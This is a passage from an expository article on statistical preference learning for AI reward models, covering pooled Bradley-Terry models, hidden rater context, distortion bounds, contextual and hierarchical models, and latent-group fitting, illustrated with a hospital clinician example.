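The medium summary has the lowest average but gets the highest pooled score. Type A chooses it over the long summary 5% of the time, while types B and C each do so 73% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. By symmetry, the average against the short summary is also 50.3%.

The fitted score of the medium summary is only about 0.01 higher than the other two. If the starting model gave all three summaries equally often, training would make the medium summary only 14% likelier than either of the others, even with β = 0.1. The bigger loss is that the system doesn't learn to favor the short and long summaries, which training on the true averages with the same penalty would make about 28 times likelier than the medium one.

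HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, provides a more realistic test. Raters judged some of its pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, so the hidden context is the instruction the rater was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on each part and on both together, then used them to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model was also somewhat worse than the helpfulness model at predicting which answers raters found helpful (68.2% against 72.6%). Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores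 so that such conflicts become visible.

### Anonymous choices do not reveal the average

In general, no fitting method can recover average utility from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations judging responses A and B, where A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. If raters always choose the response with the higher utility, both populations split 50–50. The data are identical, so any method must rank the responses the same way for both populations, and the ranking will be wrong for one of them.

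The proof assumes that raters never make mistakes. Choice noise gives some information about the strength of preferences, because a rater with a weak preference sometimes chooses the other response and one with a strong preference rarely does. But it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 70% of a hospital's clinicians have a score difference of +1 in favour of the thorough answer and 30% have a difference of −3. The pooled chance is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526, so the fitted difference is +0.10, while the true average is −0.2. A hospital where everyone had a difference of +0.10 would produce the same percentage. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to every continuous model of choice with at least two types of rater. Halpern and colleagues add that the problem disappears only if the link function, which turns score differences into probabilities, is a straight line. The logistic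 curve flattens at both ends, so a very strong preference affects the pooled percentage little more than a strong one does.

In the original hospital example, the pooled model does better than this. With 70% of labels from busy shifts, the fitted average difference is −0.36, close to the true value of −0.40, because the preferences on either side are equally strong. But the true average depends on the staffing schedule, so even a method that recovered it perfectly would give a result that changes with the schedule.

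An anonymous dataset doesn't show which comparisons came from the same rater, even if it has billions of labels. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough to estimate how widely raters differ, and they use the estimate to correct DPO's loss. Numerical ratings would also help in principle, because ordinary least-squares regression on true utilities recovers their average, but real ratings also depend on how harsh each rater is.

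### When pooling does no harm

Raters can disagree a great deal without changing how the pooled model ranks responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues split each rater's utility for a response into the average across raters and that rater's deviation from it. If the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses, then under a mild technical condition the pooled model ranks responses by average utility. The deviations need not have the logistic shape that makes the Bradley-Terry probabilities exact. Because opinions are spread equally around every response's average, being divisive or bland gives a response no advantage, and the response with the higher average wins more often.

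This condition fails if clinicians mark down long answers only when they are busy, because opinion is then more divided about long answers than about medium-length ones.

Differences in carelessness alone are also fairly harmless. In the earlier example where half the raters guess, the predicted percentages were wrong, but A still beat B and B still beat C. Guessing moves every percentage towards 50% but never past it, so the order stays the same. The scores do shrink, so a developer who keeps the same drift penalty will get a system that follows the preferences less strongly.

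### The choice of comparisons matters too

A Borda count is an average over alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives the raters see. In the example with responses A, B and C, B comes first because it beats C so often. If a developer removes C, A comes first. When A and B are equally common, B comes first once C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses.

Shirali and colleagues show how small the change can be. Two equally common types of rater give three responses these scores:

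| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Raters choose response 1 over response 2 in 49.8% of comparisons, an almost even split. They choose response 1 over response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, but response 2 over response 3 in only 52.0%. When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the rest are split equally between the other two, the standard model ranks response 2 first, which is correct by average utility. When response 3 makes up 4%, the model ranks response 1 first. This change in ranking occurs even with unlimited comparisons.

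The amount of choice noise can also change the ranking. If all three responses are equally common, response 1 ranks first at the usual noise level (scale k = 1), but response 2 ranks first if k falls to 0.5. A tired group of raters could therefore produce a different winner even though none of them had changed their mind about any response.

To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different political groups liked each answer option. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, shifting about 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. A statistical model converted the survey answers into scores, and nobody had compared the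 options in pairs. The result is fairly reassuring, since the ranking for the other 80% of questions didn't depend on the sampling.

Language models make the problem worse by producing many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia and others showing that near-duplicates can change the scores of unrelated responses. If a hospital's model wrote ten paraphrases of one poor answer, the score of the good answer that beat it most easily would rise. Procaccia's group proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity.

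According to Munos and colleagues, the underlying issue is that a reward model takes one response and implicitly compares it with the responses in its training data. Their preference model, which takes both responses in a pair as input, is much less sensitive to how the developers sampled the responses, but the staffing schedule would affect it as much as it would a reward model.

### How far the result can fall short

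Economists and computer scientists measure this kind of failure by *distortion*, the highest average utility that any system could achieve divided by what the trained system achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the benefit that was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for raters whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model with scale k. They show that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

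(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses. For a pooled Bradley-Terry model with no drift penalty, they prove that distortion is at most the square of this number.

| Scale k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for the pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
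| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for the pooled model lies between the last two columns, and for large k it is at least about k. More reliable raters make the problem harder. A rater who nearly always picks the better response does so whether it is much better or only slightly better, so the choices contain less information about how strong the preference is.

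The proof of the lower bound uses a minority with strong preferences. For k = 5, suppose 20% of raters value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the special response can't be identified from the data. Its average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of each other response. When there are many responses, a method that has to guess will almost certainly miss the special one.

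The drift penalty can make distortion far worse, so that it grows exponentially in k. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, raters mostly compare responses A and B with a popular response C, which the starting model almost never gives. A tiny minority loves B, which makes B slightly more likely than A to beat C, even though the majority prefers A to B. B therefore gets a higher score than A. Because the penalty keeps the system from giving C, the system must choose between A and B, and it chooses B, which almost nobody wants. If the pairs are sampled in a correlated way, distortion has no upper limit.

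This result depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the starting model gives. Developers often have the starting model write the responses that raters compare, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad distortion can be when the two match. They also analyse Nash learning, a method from Munos and colleagues that trains a system to give a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion, however the responses are sampled and whatever the penalty.

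Even the best guarantee for the whole population doesn't protect each group within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison for each of about 3,000 people who had rated four coffees, then measured distortion in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. In the worst-off group, Nash learning with one policy for everyone had an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Relative to random serving, training raised welfare for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. A method that used group membership reduced the worst-group figure to 1.08.

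### Why pooled models work as well as they do

Distortion results describe worst cases, and developers have built useful systems on pooled reward models for years. Xiao and colleagues try to explain this success. They argue that usually only one person labels each pair, so the recorded preference for that pair is 0% or 100%. If every pair gets exactly one label, a response's Borda count is its number of wins. A response that wins all its comparisons must then come first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the pooled model recovers that ranking.

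The theorem is correct, but it shows less than it seems to, because each pair has only one label and that label counts as the majority. The pooled model reproduces the labels developers collected, which may not match what most raters would have chosen. In the hospital with 70% of labels from busy shifts, a single label for the pair favours the thorough answer 41% of the time, depending on who was asked. A reward model also generalises across similar prompts, so it would learn something close to the pooled percentage anyway. Xiao and colleagues themselves say the good behaviour is largely incidental and results from the cost of paying for more labels.

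They recommend that developers who can afford several labels per pair take a majority vote before training. The model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. This would put A first in the example with A, B and C. Majority voting would also turn a 59–41 split between busy and rested clinicians into a unanimous preference for the brief answer, so the reward model would learn nothing about the disagreement.

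More direct evidence suggests that pooling often does only moderate damage. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the pooled labels. It agreed with the true average preference on 89.6% of test pairs. A version trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. These users differed only in the length they preferred, and length is easy for a model to detect, so real disagreements could be harder.

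The Borda theorem also does not fully describe real reward models, because they compute scores from text and cannot set each one freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a linear final layer can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. The same parameters must fit all the comparisons, so training may misrank a pair on which everyone agrees in order to fit others that are more numerous or affect the loss more.

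## Adding recorded context to the Bradley-Terry model

If the hospital records who judged each pair and how busy they were, it can give this information to the reward model. The pooled model then becomes a contextual model, whose score for a response also depends on recorded facts about the rater or the situation. How these facts enter the formula matters, because the most obvious way of adding them has no effect.

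### Why a workload term cancels

Suppose busy clinicians score everything 2 points lower, and the hospital adds a term for this to every score:

score = r(x, y) − 2 × busy

where "busy" is 1 at high workload and 0 otherwise. At low workload, a junior might give the thorough answer 1.5 and the brief one 0. At high workload, the scores become −0.5 and −2. The difference is 1.5 both times, so the model predicts that juniors choose the thorough answer 82% of the time however busy they are. The workload term is in both scores, and it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers could not even estimate the −2, because every other value gives the same predictions. The same is true of seniority, nationality or any other variable that describes only the rater.

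Fang and colleagues survey covariate-assisted Bradley-Terry models, which add measured variables to the scores. Such a variable affects the predicted outcome if it differs between the two things being compared, because the model subtracts one score from the other. The models can include home advantage in sport, for example, because only one of the two teams is at home. The survey leaves out effects of the person judging, partly because much of the statistical theory for them is still missing.

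Another option is to add the rater's term after the subtraction. Lamparth and colleagues did this for their psychiatry experts, with the formula

σ(γ + α × score difference)

in which each expert has an offset γ and a slope α. The offset does not cancel, but it favours whichever answer comes first in the formula. If two answers are equally good and γ is 0.5, the model gives the first answer a 62% chance, and if the answers swap places, it gives the other one 62%. This could describe a rater who leans towards the answer on the left of the screen. It can't describe a clinician who wants the shorter answer wherever it appears. Lamparth and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to smooth the data and to capture how sharply each expert separates the options.

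### Letting context change the weight of a feature

To affect a comparison, workload has to interact with some feature of the responses, such as their length. The bilinear score is a simple way to do this:

r(x, y, c) = φ(x, y)ᵀ(β + Wc)

- φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describe response y to prompt x, such as its length or how many sources it cites. These are its features.
- c is a list of recorded facts about the rater and the situation.
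- β is a list with one weight for each feature, which applies when every entry in c is 0. (It has nothing to do with the drift penalty, which has the same symbol.)
- W is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each recorded fact. Each entry is the change in that feature's weight when that fact goes up by 1.
- The raised T means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up.

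The hospital example needs only one feature, length, which is 1 for the thorough answer and 0 for the brief one. The context c has two entries, high workload and seniority, each 1 or 0. A junior at low workload is the baseline, so β = 1.5. High workload changes the weight of length by −2 and seniority changes it by −1, so W = (−2, −1). The score difference between the two answers is

1.5 − 2 × busy − 1 × senior

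which gives +1.5 and −0.5 for juniors at low and high workload, and +0.5 and −1.5 for seniors. These are the true differences from the original table. Workload no longer cancels, because it now multiplies length and the answers differ in length. If two answers are equally long, the model still predicts that workload makes no difference.

Developers fit this model with ordinary logistic regression. For each comparison, they compute the difference between the responses on every feature, then multiply each difference by each recorded fact to get the extra predictors. If the four kinds of clinician supply equal numbers of labels, the pooled model has a log loss of 0.69, no better than guessing. The model with both facts reaches 0.57, the lowest loss possible given the randomness in the clinicians' choices. With workload alone the loss is 0.59, and with seniority alone it is 0.67, so workload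 improves the predictions far more in this example, although the hospital can record seniority much more easily. Leaving out seniority also shrinks the fitted effect of workload from −2 to −1.89, because the model then averages the probabilities of juniors and seniors.

The data must vary enough to separate the effects. If seniors judged only on busy days and juniors only on quiet ones, the hospital would see a total drop of 3 and could not tell how much of it came from workload. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) gives the general condition that the products of feature differences and recorded facts must vary in every direction. This holds if the pairs and the raters are both varied enough and the pairs do not depend on who judges them.

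A fitted contextual model also lets developers separate the mix of raters in the data from the mix of people who will use the system. If half the hospital's staff are senior, the average score difference is 1 − 2f, where f is the share of busy shifts. A hospital that collected 70% of its labels on busy shifts can calculate that the average would be +0.4, instead of −0.4, if only 30% of shifts were busy. Lee and colleagues distinguish two uses. If the system has the user's context, it can adapt each response. Otherwise it has to give everyone the same response, but developers can choose that response to suit the expected users rather than the raters. Their example is a system trained on feedback from college students and then deployed to preschool children. That is a bold extrapolation, since the children's weights would have to be estimated from those of adults.

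*Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a related formula to rank language models on questions about anatomy. The context is the prompt, and each language model has its own list of weights, so the effect of the context doesn't cancel. Separate weights work for a fixed set of language models, but a reward model has to score new responses, so it needs to attach its weights to features.

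### Thousands of features

A real reward model takes its features from the last layer of a language model. According to Lee and colleagues, that layer had 4,096 units in InstructGPT's reward model. If developers recorded 20 facts about each rater, W would have 4,096 × 20 = 81,920 entries, all of which they would have to estimate from labels that indicate only which of two responses the rater preferred.

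Lee and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by assuming that W has low rank, so the recorded facts affect the feature weights only through a few combined scores. With rank 1, the 20 facts combine into a single score, which might represent how hurried the rater is. As this score rises, all the feature weights change in fixed proportions. Rank 2 allows two such scores, and W then needs at most (4,096 + 20) × 2 = 8,232 parameters, about a tenth of the full table.

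The saving restricts how context can act, because with a rank-1 W, workload and seniority must shift the feature weights in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. That would suit a hospital where the only effect of either is to make clinicians want shorter answers. If busy clinicians want shorter answers and senior ones want more citations, W needs a rank of at least 2.

Lee and colleagues prove that the trained system's shortfall from the best possible one is at most roughly proportional to the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons. Their guarantee assumes that W has low rank and that the fitting procedure starts close to the truth. The starting point matters because the rank limit makes the fitting problem non-convex, so a search can settle on a poor solution. In practice they start from an estimate made without the rank limit, which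 needs plenty of data. Their method also lowers the scores of responses for which there is little evidence. It beat existing methods in simulations and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which reward models that score responses differently stand in for people, and its advantage was largest with many features and a low true rank. It also stayed stable when they added meaningless features. These results don't establish how many factors are needed to describe real clinicians' preferences.

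### When the effects of workload and seniority do not add up

The bilinear score adds the effects of the recorded facts together, so on its own it can't capture the greater effect that fatigue seems to have on junior radiologists. Suppose high workload lowers the juniors' difference by 2.0 as before, but lowers the seniors' difference by only 0.5, from +0.5 to 0. With equal numbers of each kind of clinician, the best additive model gets all four groups wrong:

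| Clinician | Workload | True chance of choosing the thorough answer | Prediction of the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Low | 82% | 74% |
| Junior | High | 38% | 46% |
| Senior | Low | 62% | 70% |
| Senior | High | 50% | 42% |

Adding a third entry to c, busy × senior, which is 1 only for seniors at high workload, lets the model fit all four groups exactly. Its entry in W is +1.5, the amount by which the workload effect is smaller for seniors. An additive model would still be enough if the effects differed in size only on the probability scale. In the original example, high workload lowers the probability by 44 percentage points for both groups, but from other starting points a drop of 2.0 in the score difference can change the probability much less.

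Adding every possible product is rarely practical. Ten recorded facts make 45 pairs, and each product needs enough labels from raters to whom both facts apply. Hospitals may have very few judgements from senior pharmacists on busy night shifts, for example. A product is worth adding when there is a prior reason to expect an interaction, such as the evidence on tired residents, or when the additive model's predictions are clearly wrong for one combination of facts.

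### Small groups and hierarchical models

A contextual model can also give each group, or even each rater, separate weights. The estimates for small groups are then mostly noise. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists have made only 20 comparisons between a thorough and a brief answer, and the raw estimate of their score difference is +1.0. The sampling variance of this estimate is about

1 / (n × p × (1 − p))

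where n is the number of comparisons and p = σ(1.0) = 0.73. For n = 20 the variance is 0.25, which means a standard error of 0.5. The true difference could easily be 0 or 2.

Hierarchical models deal with this by treating the groups' true differences as draws from a common distribution and pulling each raw estimate towards the overall mean. The weight on the group's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V)

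where τ² is the variance of the true differences between groups and V is the sampling variance. If the overall mean is 0 and τ² is 0.25, the pharmacists' estimate gets a weight of about 0.50, so it shrinks from 1.0 to 0.50. With 200 comparisons V falls to 0.025, the weight rises to 0.91, and the estimate shrinks only to 0.91. A group with no data at all gets the overall mean.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance of the raw estimates from their variance. If the result is negative, he sets it to zero, and every rater gets the mean. He applied this to 1,394 raters in PRISM, fitting a straight line for each one from a reward model's score to the rater's own 0–100 ratings. The line's offset reflects how generous the rater was, and its slope reflects how strongly the ratings responded to the score. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one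 line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 with shrunken lines.

The benefit for comparisons is smaller. A rater's offset cancels, and a positive slope never changes which of two responses has the higher score. So Raj found the same accuracy on pairs, 68.3%, with and without the shrunken lines. The log loss on pairs improved by 5.7%, but the median pair hardly changed. Raj links the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets should cancel in log loss as well.

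Raj also tested whether demographic groups could replace the individual estimates. Of six attributes, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was significantly related to the offset after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. A few recorded attributes therefore can't be assumed to capture how people rate. However, this result concerns how raters use the scale, and two groups with identical offsets and slopes could still prefer different answers.

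Shrinkage makes predictions less accurate for small groups whose preferences really are unusual. If the pharmacists' true difference is +1.0, a model fitted to 20 of their comparisons will typically predict that they choose the thorough answer about 62% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. Developers can reduce this error by using more levels, so that the model pulls its estimate for a junior pharmacist towards other pharmacists before it pulls the pharmacists towards the whole staff.

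### Changed preferences or noisier choices

The models above assume that context changes what clinicians prefer. But a busy clinician might keep the same preferences and apply them less reliably. The choice-noise formula σ(k × score difference) represents this with a lower k.

Noise alone can't move a probability across one half. The juniors in the hospital example choose the thorough answer 82% of the time when rested and 38% when busy. No positive k can account for this shift, so their preference must have changed.

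A smaller fall has more than one possible explanation. Suppose the score difference is 1.5 for rested clinicians, but busy ones choose as if it were 0.5, so their chance of choosing the thorough answer falls from 82% to 62%. High workload may have reduced their scale to k = 1/3 (1.5/3 = 0.5), or it may have lowered the value of the thorough answer by 1 (1.5 − 1 = 0.5). The hospital can't determine which is right from this pair alone, however much data it collects.

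A second pair of answers can help show whether busy clinicians are noisier or want shorter answers. Suppose rested clinicians prefer another thorough answer to another brief one by only 0.4. If busy clinicians are noisier, the difference becomes 0.4/3 = 0.13, and they choose the thorough answer 53% of the time. If they want shorter answers, the difference becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and they choose it 35% of the time. With about 60 judgements of this pair by busy clinicians, a standard significance test would detect the shift about 80% of the time.

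A pair of equally long answers that differ in accuracy would also help distinguish a change in how clinicians value length from an increase in noise. If the reward difference on this pair is 1.5 for rested clinicians, they choose the more accurate answer 82% of the time. Busy clinicians would do the same if they only valued length differently, but noise would lower the figure to 62%.

Research on decision-making gives some reason to expect noise. When people in experiments chose between gambles, between payments at different times or between moves in a game, having to remember other information at the same time mostly made their choices less consistent and changed their preferences little. Experiments on risk alone have had mixed results, with some finding more caution under mental load and others less. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis,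 explains that in most risk-taking tasks, someone who chooses at random looks like someone who enjoys risk, so researchers can mistake an increase in errors for a change in preference. Similarly, if most pairs in a dataset favour the thorough answer, exhausted clinicians who guess will choose the brief answer more often, which will look like a shift in preference towards brevity.

### What counts as noise depends on a convention

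When a model has several features, developers need to fix the scale in some way before they can separate noise from preference. Suppose the fitted weights for accuracy and completeness are 1.2 and 0.8 when clinicians are rested, and 0.9 and 0.1 when they are busy. There are at least two ways to describe this change:

| Convention | k, rested | k, busy | Weights, rested | Weights, busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
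| The weights add up to 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| The weight of accuracy is 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 and 0.67 | 1 and 0.11 |

Both descriptions give exactly the same predictions, but k halves under the first and falls by a quarter under the second. Only the ratio between the weights is the same in both, so a finding that busy clinicians care less about completeness relative to accuracy is safer than a finding about how much noisier they are.

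*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the first convention. Its method infers a noise parameter and the weight a user gives to each of up to 29 qualities of a text, then combines language models trained on the separate qualities in proportion to those weights. With 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the combined model won 91.7% of decided comparisons against an equal mixture on radiology summaries, and 64.3% on stories. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90% intervals for the weights multiplied by the scale contained the true values about 89% of the time with just 10 comparisons. The method requires every weight to be zero or positive, so it would need a separate feature for brevity to represent busy clinicians who dislike length.

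Economists and market researchers have argued about this problem for decades. If one group of customers chooses more decisively than another, all its coefficients are larger, and a marketer who looks at the price coefficient may wrongly conclude that the group cares more about price. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a view among researchers that much of the apparent variation in taste comes from such differences in scale. It combines differences in scale and in individual weights in one model, and compares that model with simpler versions on 10 datasets. Estimating both takes more respondents, and more choices from each, than commercial market research usually collects. Preference datasets with one label per pair and few repeats are even less suited to it.

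### Giving raters a reliability score

Many researchers who model differences between raters let only k vary. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) sets out three versions: the same k for everyone, a separate k for each rater, and a k that also depends on the context of the question. The third version allows for a rater who is reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), also raises this possibility. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* supports the third version, since it found that raters' inconsistency depended more on the theme than on the person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets k separately for each comparison, according to how much bias is likely in the feedback.

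A lower k makes sense if the rater is careless, but it does harm if the rater wants something different. Suppose half the juniors' labels come from busy shifts. A pooled model fitted to the juniors alone gives the thorough answer an advantage of +0.40. If developers assume that the busy juniors are just unreliable and set their k to 1/3, the advantage rises to about +1.08. The busy juniors' labels now affect the score less, so it moves toward what the rested juniors prefer, even though the busy ones really did prefer brief answers.

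*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two models that allow a rater's choices to be reversed. In one, each rater has a probability q of reporting the choice that the shared scores imply, and otherwise reports the opposite. The other lets the scale be negative. With a scale of −1/3, a difference of 1.5 becomes −0.5, which matches the busy juniors' 38%. But the same scale would apply to every pair, so the model would also predict that busy juniors prefer less accurate answers. A negative scale suits a rater who is malicious or has misread the instructions. Allowing negative scales also makes the signs of the scores ambiguous, because reversing the sign of every score and every rater's scale gives identical predictions. To resolve this, developers have to assume that most raters are trustworthy or check some of the labels against known answers.

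Lee and colleagues show that a rater-specific scale is a special case of their bilinear model. If c includes a constant entry for the baseline and the scale is a linear function of the recorded facts, the full table of weights has rank 1. All raters then weigh the features in the same proportions and differ only in how strongly, or in which direction, the features affect their choices. Giving each predefined group its own preferences is another special case, in which c has one entry per group.

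### Weights that depend on the pair

In other models, the weight of a feature depends on which items are being compared. The model that Bower and Balzano applied to legislative districts uses only a fixed number of features on which the two items differ most, and weights them from one shared list. It can therefore produce preference cycles even though everyone has the same underlying ranking. It doesn't use any information about the rater. A developer could add workload to the model, for example by assuming that busy clinicians consider fewer features, but would first need evidence that they do.

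Circumstances can also change what a feature means. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should keep away from a stove only when the stove is hot. The owner values safety just as much when the stove is cold, but distance from it no longer affects safety. In the paper's method, people first say in which of two situations the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The method then learns how much they value each feature relative to the others. In experiments with simulated users, it needed a tenth as many preference questions as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy, and 12 people were able to teach it their own preferences in person.

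Similarly, the clinicians may want a safe decision as soon as possible on every shift, but find long answers more burdensome on busy ones. The bilinear score gives the same predictions whether workload changes what clinicians want or only how burdensome they find long answers. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' approach helps when circumstances have the same effect across tasks, because a developer can then learn that effect once and reuse it.

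### What clinicians value and what they can carry out

A clinician may also reject a recommendation because they don't feel able to carry it out. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from cases where clinicians override an AI system's recommendation. In its main example, guidelines recommend that a patient with heart failure take an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces the risk of hospital admission. The nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started a patient on one, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A standard preference model would treat his choice as a preference against the drug. The framework came out of work in a live clinical deployment, but its predictions are still being validated and its numerical examples are only illustrations.

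Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types and would use each one differently:

| Reason for the override | Example | What developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient says they have not been taking their medication | Improve the record of the patient's condition |
| Clinical judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because of a high potassium level | Update the reward model |
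| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient on this visit | Leave the override out |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Record the protocol as context |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this treatment | Update a separate model of the clinician's capability |

Their capability score κ runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between clinicians and areas of medicine and change over time. It sets the choice-noise scale:

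k = k₀ + k₁ × κ

with both constants positive, so more capable clinicians have more influence on the reward model. Developers would fit the two models in turn. They hold the reward model fixed and rate each clinician by how well it predicts their choices, then hold those ratings fixed and update the reward model. Singh and colleagues also distinguish the ability to carry out an action safely from the tendency to put patients' outcomes ahead of, for example, what the payment system rewards. Their equations use a single number for κ, however, and they leave the use of two to later work.

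The capability model is meant to prevent "suppression bias", in which a system stops making correct recommendations because many clinicians find them hard to carry out. In the paper's example, 70% of clinicians override the right treatment because their capability is low (κ about 0.2). An ordinary model learns from these overrides that referral is better. The capability model gives more weight to the 30% who accept the treatment, which is meant to restore the correct ranking.

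The formula does not fully support this example. At any positive scale, a clinician picks the better action more than half the time, so noise alone would not lead most clinicians to override it. The correction can still work by weighting the labels, because Singh and colleagues use the scale both in the choice formula and as a weight on each label. If all the less capable clinicians override the better action and all the capable ones accept it, the model recovers the correct ranking only when the capable clinicians' scale is more than about 1.5 times the others'.

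An interaction like those in W would explain the overrides better. Suppose the treatment is worth 1 more than referral, but carries a penalty of 2 × (1 − κ) for clinicians who lack the skill. For a clinician with κ = 0.2, the difference is then 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so they override the treatment 65% of the time, compared with 27% for a fully capable clinician. Developers could train the system on the treatment's value without the penalty, and use the penalty to decide which clinicians need training or support.

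Clinicians' choices can't show whether the penalty reflects a lack of skill or a sound judgement that a specialist should handle the case. Rating clinicians by how well the reward model predicts their choices is also circular, since those who share its mistakes will get high ratings. Singh and colleagues would therefore check the reward model against what later happened to patients. This needs careful causal analysis, because patients whose doctors override a recommendation may have been sicker to begin with. They also warn that if a system wrongly stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so no new data will reveal the mistake. As a safeguard, they suggest that the system occasionally make recommendations it rates poorly, on cases set aside for checking.

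The workflow category fits the hospital example less well. Singh and colleagues would discard an override caused by lack of time, because the clinician agrees with the recommendation in principle. But in the hospital example, lack of time is why a busy clinician finds the brief answer more useful. Clinicians also do not usually say why they overrode a recommendation, so developers would have to infer the reason from patterns in their choices.

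## Inferring groups and contexts that were not recorded

A hospital that recorded neither seniority nor workload may still have an anonymous ID for each clinician. It can then use each clinician's choices to infer unrecorded similarities, because clinicians who keep picking brief answers probably have something in common. How much the hospital can infer depends on how many choices each clinician made and whether those choices came from one shift or several.

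### Sorting raters into latent groups

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models assumes that there are a few latent groups, each with its own scores, and that every rater belongs to one of them. Fitting it is circular, since developers need the groups to estimate the scores and the scores to work out the groups. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

1. For each rater, compute the probability of belonging to each group. This is the group's share of all raters, multiplied by the probability of that rater's choices under the group's current scores, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
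2. Set each group's share to its average membership probability. Then refit each group's scores to everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater's by the probability that the rater belongs to the group.

Suppose two clinicians, A and B, each compare a thorough answer with a brief one on three questions. A chooses the thorough answer twice and B never does. The starting guess is two equally large groups with score differences of +1 and −1, so group 1 chooses the thorough answer 73.1% of the time and group 2 does so 26.9% of the time. For clinician A, the first step gives

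- group 1: 0.5 × 0.731² × 0.269 = 0.072
- group 2: 0.5 × 0.269² × 0.731 = 0.026

so A belongs to group 1 with probability 0.072/(0.072 + 0.026) = 0.73. For B, the same calculation gives 0.05. The second step produces new estimates for both groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clinicians | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Weighted share of thorough choices | 0.626 | 0.147 |
| New score difference | +0.52 | −1.76 |

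With these estimates, A's probability of belonging to group 1 rises to 0.84, and the next round begins. Two clinicians are far too few in practice. If the updates continued, group 2's score difference would fall without limit, because B never chose a thorough answer.

Each round of EM fits the data at least as well as the last, and under mild conditions EM converges to a stationary point (*Users as Annotators*, 2025), which may not be the best fit. For example, if both groups start with identical scores, every rater's membership probabilities equal the group shares and the groups never separate.

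In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) start from a simpler clustering method to reduce this risk. They use EM to train one language model per group, weighting each rater's comparisons in the DPO loss by the estimated probability that the rater belongs to that group. They concede that real preferences probably vary continuously, so the groups are an approximation. Developers also have to choose the number of groups and work out what each one represents, since the fitted groups have no labels. One group might be senior clinicians, for example, or clinicians who read answers on their phones.

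### Why one choice per rater is not enough

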